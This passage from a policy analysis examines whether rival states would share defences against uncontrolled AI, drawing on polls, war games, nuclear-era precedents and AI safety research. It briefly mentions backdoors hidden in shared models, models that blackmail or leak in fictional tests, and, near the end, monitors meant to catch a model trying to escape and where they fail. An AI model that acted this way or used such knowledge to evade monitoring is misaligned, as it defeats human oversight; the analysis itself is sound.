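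None of these questions is about whether the United States should give China a working defence. Voters who accept stricter rules at home give up some speed but hand nothing to a rival. The nearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted that June. Fifty-five per cent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 per cent opposed it. About three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans wanted to keep AI from America's adversaries. In the same survey, 82 per cent said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they controlled it. Widespread concern about losing control of AI thus coexisted with a wish to keep it from adversaries such as China.

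Fear of other people also competes with fear of AI. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, observed that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Those people are not necessarily Chinese officials, but a public more worried about misuse might hesitate to spread a tool that both repairs software flaws and exploits them.

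Grieco expected states losing ground to care most about relative gains, but opinion among American voters gives this only mixed support. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36 per cent thought China was ahead in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was. Yet Republicans were more likely than Democrats both to think the United States was ahead (17 against 9 per cent) and to call leadership extremely or very important (54 against 34 per cent). Party loyalty may explain this better than beliefs about decline.

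### Opinion in China and elsewhere

Evidence on Chinese opinion about AI is thinner. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* (2024) found that only about a quarter of the students surveyed thought AI would develop safely whether or not China and the United States cooperated. These students are not typical of the Chinese public, but some may later work in China's government or AI companies.

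Surveys of the wider Chinese public cover views of the United States in general. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports two surveys, one of 1,428 people in the summer of 2025 and one of 2,506 that ended on 1 January 2026. Respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's security but thought China could potentially cooperate with it. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report that in spring 2025 only 17 per cent of respondents considered the United States a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment. Like American respondents, Chinese respondents see the other country as a rival but are willing to deal with it. It is hard to know how freely Chinese respondents answer questions about foreign policy.

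People in the two leading AI powers differ from people in other countries on who should regulate AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared public opinion in seven countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

One explanation, consistent with a theory of relative gains, is that citizens of the leading powers have more to lose from common rules. Another is that they trust their own governments, or distrust international bodies, for reasons unrelated to AI. Across the seven countries combined, respondents who favoured international collaboration even if it meant giving up some sovereignty were also more likely to want international rules for AI. That fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

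### Strategy games

Unlike poll respondents, players in a strategy exercise can bargain, spy and change their minds. In Intelligence Rising, an exercise first developed in 2018, players act as governments and AI developers while the technology advances. It is meant to help them explore possible futures and make them aware of catastrophic risks.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports the impressions of three senior facilitators from 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but then often had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators came to think that races were destabilising and that cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

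These themes do not separate a promise to slow down from the transfer of a safety technique, so they cannot show how often players would share a technique. They do suggest that an agreement may be easier to reach than to maintain, as it was for the allies in the contest experiments. The facilitators also helped shape what they observed, because they ran a game meant partly to teach players about the risks.

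RAND's Los Angeles exercises came closer to a decision about sharing, but the players did not have to hand over a defence and face the consequences.

### How far players and voters resemble governments

A student in a climate game risks €40 and will probably never meet the other players again, whereas governments risk far more and can remember and retaliate for decades. Tavoni and colleagues warn against extrapolating too far from their results, partly because real negotiators do not have a known target. It seems safer to rely on these games for the direction of an effect than for its size. For example, groups succeeded more often when the danger was greater, but a game with six students cannot show how much danger would make two governments cooperate.

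Governments also act as groups, which tend to be more suspicious than individuals. Wildschut and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally compete harder with each other than individuals do. Experiments on individuals may therefore overstate how cooperative rival governments are.

*Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes an attempt to make the players more like states. Eighteen players formed six "countries" of three. In the full study (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), countries could elect representatives to play for them and vote them out after each game. They tended to elect selfish players. These representatives paid less than their share and would not give more, and fairer players made up almost all of the difference. Everyone gained, but the selfish countries gained most.

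Grieco expected states to reject this kind of bargain. Players accepted it because the alternative was disaster, which supports Lieshout's reply to him. But here too, the winners could not use their gains against the others.

Voters' views also matter because voters choose some governments, but leaders need not share those views. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, although 64 per cent of adults in the Associated Press poll thought the technology was developing too fast. A leader may thus be more sensitive to relative gains than the public is. The public could also be more sensitive than a leader. A president who wanted to lend China a defence would face voters who mostly believe that whatever helps Chinese companies can help the Chinese military.

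Polls are therefore more useful for judging what a government could defend in public than for predicting what it would do in a crisis. Opinion could change within days of an attack like the one in RAND's scenario. The officials who played that scenario are better stand-ins for real decision-makers than students are, but they could only guess at Beijing's response. Exercises in which Chinese and American officials each played their own government would replace some of that guesswork with evidence.

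## Historical cases of rivals offering or refusing to share a defence

Governments have sometimes had to decide whether to give a rival something that would make both sides safer. None of them faced an AI beyond human control, but they were making real decisions, unlike students in laboratory experiments or voters in polls. The United States considered sharing locks for nuclear weapons, missile defences and a method of measuring nuclear tests. Scientists have also debated whether anyone should develop the means to deflect an asteroid, a danger with no human enemy behind it.

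### Locks for nuclear weapons

By about 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe, and its control over some of them was weak. According to a history of nuclear locks on a Columbia University website, American inspectors at a German airfield found a German pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and one of the inspectors told him to shoot the bomb instead.

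The permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Declassified papers at the National Security Archive show that officials wanted it in case an ally seized a weapon or someone made "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands.

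The United States also had a reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, since a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could kill many Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the United States shared basic designs for these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They write that it could do so because both sides clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

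The earliest PAL was a three-digit combination lock. Some versions blocked the space where the firing parts had to go, and others interrupted an electrical circuit. Soviet engineers would have learned almost nothing about bombs from that description, and they could build their own locks without trusting American hardware.

Even so, a lock has some military value. The American armed forces resisted PALs for years, and accepted them partly because locked weapons could be dispersed in a crisis with little risk of losing control of them. Dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy, so good locks might have made the Soviet arsenal more survivable as well as safer. American officials evidently considered this a small drawback, even within months of the Cuban missile crisis, when relations with the Soviet Union were about as bad as they ever became.

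It is hard to establish how much the information changed Soviet practice. A government can explain to its rival how a lock works, but can't make the rival install one or use it properly. Even in the United States, the unlocking code at missile silos was for a time eight zeros, according to the Columbia University history.

### China and Pakistan

Later locks were harder to share. Designers realised that a thief could wire around the early PALs, so they buried the devices deep inside the weapon. They also made some weapons disable themselves after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock. An engineer may have to reveal how the warhead fits together to explain how such a lock resists tampering.

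David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share PAL technology with China in the 1990s for fear of teaching it too much about American weapons. The two countries did work together on other nuclear matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all three. The leader in such a relationship has more to give away. The countries later opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, but NTI (2026), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

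The question became more urgent with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001, because American officials feared that terrorists might get its weapons. Sanger and Broad reported that the Bush administration spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, including training and equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Many government experts also favoured offering PALs. The administration decided against it, citing legal restrictions. Some officials also worried about revealing weapon designs, the same concern that had stopped the transfer to China.

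Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons. Relative-gains theory usually focuses on the giver's fears, but a recipient can also refuse a defence because it doesn't trust what is inside. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI, where a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. If state A offered state B its flaw-finding model, B would have to consider whether A had built the model to overlook certain flaws.

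Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), argues that the complexity of the technology explains much about when states help rivals to secure nuclear weapons. A state can share a simple device by explaining the idea, but sharing a complex one requires long contact between specialists who trust each other enough to talk. That fits the contrast between the 1960s and the 1990s. But the recipient, the law and the politics had changed too, so the contrast doesn't show that complexity was the cause.

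### Reagan's offer to share a shield

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983, a research programme for defences, some of them in space, that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight. He promised more than once to share the results with the Soviet Union.

According to the American record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan warned the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986 that a madman might one day obtain missiles and threaten both countries. He named the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi as the sort of person who would use them. He argued that a missile shield would also protect each superpower if the other cheated on disarmament. Reagan offered to sign a treaty at once that committed the United States to share the benefits of the defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles.

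Gorbachev had suggested that the United States might strike first and use its shield to stop the retaliation. Even a shield too weak to stop a full attack could be useful to an attacker, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and A has a shield that can stop 300. If B attacks first and fires all its warheads, 700 get through and A is in ruins. But if A attacks first and destroys 80 per cent of B's warheads on the ground, B has only 200 left, and A's shield can stop them all.

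| Who has a shield | B's warheads that survive A's first strike | B's warheads that then reach A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 200 |
| Only A | 200 | 0 |
| Both | 440 | 140 |

In the last row, B's shield stops 300 of A's warheads, so the attack destroys only 56 per cent of B's arsenal. A's shield then stops 300 of B's remaining 440 warheads. Sharing the shield restores most of B's ability to retaliate, and therefore most of A's reason not to attack. Reagan's offer was a sensible answer to the first-strike problem if Gorbachev could believe it.

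Gorbachev said he could not take Reagan's offer to share the defence seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that handing over its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

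This judgement was partly about Reagan and partly about his country. A future president, Congress or the armed forces could break the promise. The United States would also have to keep it only once the shield existed, when it would have least need of Soviet goodwill. B's promise not to attack failed for the same reason in the example based on Powell's model.

Arms cuts would have made the timing worse. If A and B in the example each cut their arsenals to 500 warheads and A then struck first, B would have 100 left, and A would need a shield only a third as strong. Gorbachev was proposing to halve strategic arsenals, so he wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for ten years while the cuts took place. Reagan refused. The last American proposal, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), would have kept both countries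 in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 for ten years, while allowing the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted. The two sides disagreed about what it permitted, and the summit ended without an agreement.

According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the Soviet government also feared that successful tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there. A device that can hit a missile in flight can probably hit a satellite, whose path is much easier to predict. Reagan denied that SDI would lead to weapons for attacking targets on Earth, arguing that ballistic missiles already did that better.

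However, Soviet fear of the shield had limits. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a guide to documents from both governments, notes that Gorbachev's scientists had told him the Soviet Union could defeat such a shield cheaply with decoys and extra warheads. Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI did not worry him militarily, but that it would be difficult to persuade his people and allies to start disarming while the United States dismantled the treaty that restricted defences. He may have been hiding his concern, or the political meaning of SDI may have mattered more to him than how well it would work.

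Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer. They think Reagan, who was apparently sincere, would then have been under pressure to deliver despite fierce opposition from his own military and foreign policy establishment. Accepting a rival's offer can be a good way to find out whether they will keep it, but Gorbachev would have had to drop his demand for limits on testing in return for something he might never receive. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their position required "an exceptional level of trust".

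By the end of October 1986, Gorbachev had moved much of the way towards Reagan's terms and was ready to accept some testing outside the laboratory, though not in space. But the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan. The United States never built the shield, so nobody knows whether it would have shared it.

### Measuring each other's bombs

Less than two years after Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev let each other's weapons scientists work at their nuclear test sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 had banned underground tests with explosive yields above 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it. Both said they were keeping to the limit, though each suspected the other of exceeding it. In *Side-by-Side as Equals*, a round table in Los Alamos Science (1996), Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker recalled that about 160 claims of cheating were on file in Geneva.

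The common danger was that if neither side could trust the limit on test yields, both would have a reason to test larger weapons, and further arms control would be harder to agree. They lacked a measurement that both would believe. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, describes the three methods then in use, which differ in how much information they reveal to the other side.

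| Method | What it measures | What the host gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Ground waves, often from thousands of kilometres away | Very little |
| Hydrodynamic | The shock wave in rock close to the explosion | Access to the test site and its geology |
| Radiochemical | The products of the nuclear reactions | Possibly the design and performance of the weapon |

The US government relied on seismic stations outside the Soviet Union and put their uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. Radiochemical methods could expose design secrets and might need some knowledge of the design to work well. From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for a hydrodynamic method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole drilled near the one that holds the bomb, then track how fast the shock wave travels along the cable. A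 stronger explosion produces a faster wave.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out verification methods on two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada on 17 August and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams attended both tests and brought their own instruments. Photographs in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the tons of recording equipment that the US Air Force flew to Kazakhstan, where the Soviet hosts invited the Americans to drill a hole with their own rig. The members of an American delegation that visited in January 1988 were the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet test site.

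The hosts' main safeguard for their secrets was the method of measurement, since a cable in a separate hole responds to the rock around it and needn't touch the weapon. According to Strategic Study India's *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (2014), the rules also limited each visiting party to 45 people at a time and forbade either side to attach instruments to the other's device. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the $25 million Nevada explosion had no purpose except to demonstrate the monitoring. The hosts could therefore choose a device they did not much mind showing. The verification protocol that the two governments signed in 1990 also allowed the host to interrupt signals in the visitors' cables that had nothing to do with yield.

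The treaty came into force in 1990. Participants tend to give the experiment much of the credit, and to value the personal contact above the data. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, saying as much on the day of the first test. These participants were proud of their work, but they also had a job to do. Max Fowler of Los Alamos, who befriended a Soviet weapons scientist in the same years, recalled that it was a pleasure to exchange ideas with him "even though, or perhaps because," each was trying to get information from the other.

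It is less clear that the United States needed CORRTEX. Earlier administrations had thought seismic monitoring good enough, and Lamb reports that properly calibrating the Soviet site could reduce its uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.3. The experiment may have mattered most because it removed an objection in Washington. That would still be an achievement, since a working defence is not much use if suspicious legislators won't accept it.

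### The asteroid deflection dilemma

An asteroid a kilometre or more across could threaten civilisation. One that size hits the Earth roughly once in half a million years, so the chance in any century is about 1 in 5,000. Unlike a missile, an asteroid is not launched by anyone, so one might expect a defence against it to be easy to share.

Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro disputed this in *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994). They argued that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless one onto it. Given human fallibility, developing this ability too early might create a greater danger than the asteroids themselves. They supported searching for asteroids, but not developing the ability to move them before it was needed.

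Part of their argument is that far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle reaching out to the Moon has 60 × 60, or 3,600, times the area of the Earth's disc. If we ignore gravity, about 3,600 asteroids pass closer than the Moon for every one that hits. A defender might wait half a million years for a target, while someone looking for a weapon would have thousands of candidates in the same period.

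A weak, crude device for deflecting asteroids can be a good defence but a poor weapon. Changing an asteroid's speed by a little under 1 centimetre a second moves its path by one Earth radius over ten years, which is enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. Turning a pass at the Moon's distance into a hit takes about 60 times that change in speed. An attacker who wants to hit a region 1,000 kilometres wide also has to get the final speed right to within about a millimetre a second, whereas a defender can push too hard without doing any harm. An attacker could wait for an asteroid that was going to pass very close, or keep correcting its course, but either would take time and skill.

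An asteroid steered toward Earth would also be an odd weapon. It would take years to arrive, and other countries could see it coming and try to deflect it, whereas a nuclear missile can destroy a city within half an hour. These are strong reasons for a government that wants to win a war not to use one, but they are less reassuring about a group that wants to kill everyone or a government that makes a mistake.

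Another reply is that the danger is real, but that governments can postpone building a large deflection system until they have a target, if a survey can give decades of warning. Astronomers have now found most of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. NASA tested a small deflection system in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. NASA did this openly, against an asteroid that posed no threat, and no great power seems to have treated the test as a military one.

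Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, thought that Sagan and Ostro had missed the more likely dispute. In *The Real Deflection Dilemma* (2004), he pointed out that pushing an asteroid away moves its predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface before the point leaves the planet. If the push stops halfway, the asteroid hits people who were never in danger. Suppose the asteroid is heading for country A, and A's spacecraft begins to move the impact point across country B. A is asking B to accept a new risk so that A can escape its own. The two countries are then in a dispute over relative gains, even though neither intends to use the defence as a weapon.

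### What made a defence easier to share

The cases differ in how simple the defence was, whether a government could separate it from its own weapons, and how easily the recipient could use it to gain power.

| Defence | Simplicity | Separability from weapons | Convertibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early PALs | High: engineers could work from a description | High: the lock was an addition to the weapon | Low, though locked weapons are easier to disperse | The United States shared the basic designs |
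| Later PALs | Low | Low: the lock was part of the warhead's design | Low for the lock, higher for the knowledge that came with it | The United States withheld them from China and Pakistan |
| Missile shield | Very low | Low: it changed the value of every missile on both sides | High | Gorbachev did not believe the offer |
| CORRTEX | Moderate: the idea was simple but the equipment was bulky | High: the cable had its own hole | Low | Both sides used it at each other's sites |
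| Asteroid deflection | The physics is simple, the mission difficult | High, unless it uses nuclear explosives | Possible, but slow and easy to see | NASA tested it openly |

Simplicity helped with the early PALs, but the CORRTEX case shows that it wasn't essential. Low convertibility wasn't enough for rivals to share a defence. PALs are locks, which are about as defensive as a device can be, yet the United States withheld the later ones because of what else the recipient would learn. Separability fits the outcomes best. Rivals cooperated when one side could provide the protection without revealing the weapon next to it.

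Asteroid deflection suggests that how quickly a defence can be turned into a weapon also matters, much as Grinberg found for trade in wartime. Governments can tolerate such a defence if the conversion would take years and everyone could see it happening.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from permissive action links (PALs). The United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own sake, but it could accidentally advance Chinese AI, so it might do better to discuss risk management or incident reporting instead of technical matters. The Joint Verification Experiment gives some reason to be bolder, since it was thoroughly technical and worked because the two sides had narrowed the task to measuring a single number.

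### Limits of the comparison

Four cases can't establish any of this. Scholars discuss them because they are well documented and make good stories, and governments may have made or refused other offers that remain secret. Hostility, domestic politics and the relative strength of the two sides also varied along with the technology, so there are about as many possible explanations as cases.

Two comparisons are a little more informative. The early PALs show that rivals can share a defence even when relations are terrible. Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on the shield in 1986 but agreed on test measurements in 1988, so the leaders' personalities can't explain the difference. But relations had also improved by then, and the two men had signed a treaty in December 1987 abolishing their intermediate-range missiles.

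The cases also provide little evidence about whether sharing made anyone safer. No Soviet officer set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but nobody can tell whether American advice about locks helped prevent this.

The analogy with AI is weakest on separability, which seems to have mattered most. An engineer could describe a combination lock without describing the bomb, but nobody could separate the defensive use of A's flaw-finding model from its offensive use. Other AI defences may be easier to separate, and methods for verifying what a rival's AI is doing would be the most similar to CORRTEX. B could also keep a copy of A's model permanently, whereas the American team could take its instruments home from Kazakhstan.

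Governments also disagree about how likely an AI is to escape human control, whereas both superpowers knew what a nuclear explosion does, and astronomers anywhere can calculate an asteroid's path from the same observations. Unlike an asteroid, which can't study the spacecraft sent to intercept it, an escaped AI might capture a shared defence and learn how to evade it.

Finally, the Joint Verification Experiment was slow. Reagan proposed CORRTEX to the United Nations in 1984, and the first joint test took place four years later. The method still worked after the delay because the shock wave from a nuclear explosion behaved the same way as before. If A and B took four years to agree on how to share an AI model, both would probably have replaced it several times by then.

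## Technical assessments of which AI defences can be shared

The nuclear cases suggest that rivals share a defence more easily if they can separate it from a weapon. AI researchers have looked for a similar separation, but work meant to make a model safer often makes it better at other things too. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this side effect a capability externality. If a method raises a model's score on a safety test but also improves its general abilities, a rival who learns the method can use it to build a stronger model as well as a safer one.

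Conversely, an agent that understands the world better can do more, but it is also less likely to cause harm by accident.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. RLHF uses people's judgements to train the model for the second task. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps.

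1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers. An algorithm then adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

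The result, InstructGPT, was safer in some ways. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the text supplied, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was also much more useful, and the contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a version of GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. A state short of chips would want a method that makes small models this useful, even if it cared nothing about safety.

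InstructGPT probably contained no more knowledge than GPT-3. It scored lower on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that the researchers called an "alignment tax" and mostly reversed by mixing in some of the original training. But the method made the model easier to deploy, because a company can sell a model that follows instructions and an army can assign it tasks.

People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI development. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay defending the work, argued that imitation alone, roughly the first step of RLHF, worked nearly as well. A commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. If the essay is right about imitation, though, something like ChatGPT would have appeared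 without RLHF.

The method also works for any set of values. RAND points out that a developer could use it to train a model to support either freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Other safety research has similar side effects. Developers can use a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks to train that skill. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers with few chips, including Chinese developers under American export controls.

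### How far safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 per cent.

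| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
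| WMDP (cybersecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* found that about half of the safety tests it examined mostly tracked capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

These figures are less useful to a state deciding what to share, because they show whether more capable models get better safety scores, but not whether a technique that raises a safety score also makes a model more capable. Training a model in ethics might not improve its mathematics, even if models that are good at mathematics also do well on ethics. A test may also be unsafe to share even if its scores correlate negatively with capability, since a rival could learn from questions about cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Mazeika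 more helpfully advise applying the method to a model and measuring its effect on both safety and general ability.

Newer studies suggest that the overlap depends heavily on what researchers measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test, R-Judge, has models read records of what AI agents did and say whether it was unsafe. The official R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that models correctly called harmless correlated at only 0.16, although that correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested. The official score was also a poor measure of judgement, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

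Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models are inclined to do, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. Safe behaviour therefore seems at least partly separate from capability, so some methods may make a rival's models safer without making them much stronger.

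A filter that blocks dangerous prompts may be one defence that rivals can share. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because filters stopped the prompts before they reached the models. One state could give a rival such a filter without handing over the model behind it, much as the American team at the Soviet test site could measure an explosion without touching the bomb. But a filter works only where the owner of the machine chooses to run it, so it would not stop an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

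### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic assessment of what rivals could work on together. They consider four risks. Joint research could advance the frontier, making the world's most capable systems more dangerous. It could help a state's rival more than the state itself, which is the central fear in Grieco's theory. It could expose secrets, for example if B had to see plans of A's power grid to study how an AI might attack it. It could also give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

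They judge these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its hardware is true. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

| | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Openings for harm |
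|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Small if the checks cover only what both sides already know | Inspectors might learn about chips and security systems | A hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
| **Protocols** | Very small, since they record existing knowledge | Very small, for the same reason | Small unless they go into sensitive detail | No access to systems, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
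| **Infrastructure** | Possible, because general tools help all kinds of AI research | Possible, but partners may notice what a rival does on a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering |
| **Evaluations** | Mostly indirect, when developers start competing on a test | Serious if testers share ways to get the best performance from a model | High for weapons and cyberattacks, low for bias | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint testing |

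Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, though they don't advise against cooperating in the other two areas.

- **Verification:** A and B could develop a way to prove how much compute a developer used to train a model. The proof would not help anyone build a better model.
- **Protocols:** They could agree on what counts as an "AI incident", so that each could understand the other's records. Neither would need to reveal how its models work.
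- **Infrastructure:** They could build a joint computing centre for safety experiments. B might use its share of the chips to train a harmful system.
- **Evaluations:** They could share techniques for finding out the most that a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers need such tricks to avoid underestimating a model, but developers can use them to improve one.

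Some cooperation already takes place outside government. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

### Verification

Verification rates well in this framework largely because it adds little to a rival's capabilities. It rates less well on the risk of exposing secrets and creating opportunities for harm. A device that measures what a chip is doing may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector counting processors may also see how the building is protected. This difficulty led Vaynman and Volpe to put AI in the "dead zone" of arms control.

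However, developing an inspection method together is easier than submitting to inspection. A and B could develop a measuring device on neutral ground, and each would have more reason to trust it if both had helped design it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing the work in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a backdoor. Some proposed devices would also work regardless of the design of the chip they monitor.

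It also helps to limit in advance what a check can reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors limited to an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might be hardware that confirms a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the data or the program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, includes such hardware among its priorities because companies or states could use it to prove they were keeping a promise without exposing proprietary information.

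Engineers have used mathematical proofs to check ordinary software for decades, but Bucknall and colleagues considered these methods inadequate for language models and complex agents. Methods for checking compute were at an early stage in 2025 and would have to withstand physical tampering by the chips' owner.

### Easy to share, but how useful?

Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to assess the benefits of cooperation in each area. This omission matters because the easiest things to share may do little against an uncontrolled AI. Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. In Grieco's formula, both the partners' gains and the gap between them are close to zero.

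If an AI were already spreading through B's networks, neither a shared definition of an incident nor proof of how much compute A had used the year before would repair the flaws the AI was using. A well-aligned model or a list of flaws would help more. Bucknall and colleagues assess research on AI safety rather than transfers of this kind, but their concerns about secrets and opportunities for harm would apply to both the model and the list.

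Verification could be much more valuable before an AI escapes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats verification as groundwork for a treaty, in which two countries try out methods that a wider group could later adopt. If A could check that B was not training a superintelligence, A would have less reason to race.

The four areas are also too broad to determine what to share. Bucknall and colleagues classify systems that monitor and control AI as infrastructure, one of the harder areas, but think that rivals could evaluate these systems together at less risk than evaluating models. This could help directly against loss of control, since a monitor might catch a model trying to escape. But the results would show where the monitors fail, and both sides would have to keep that information from rivals and from the models.

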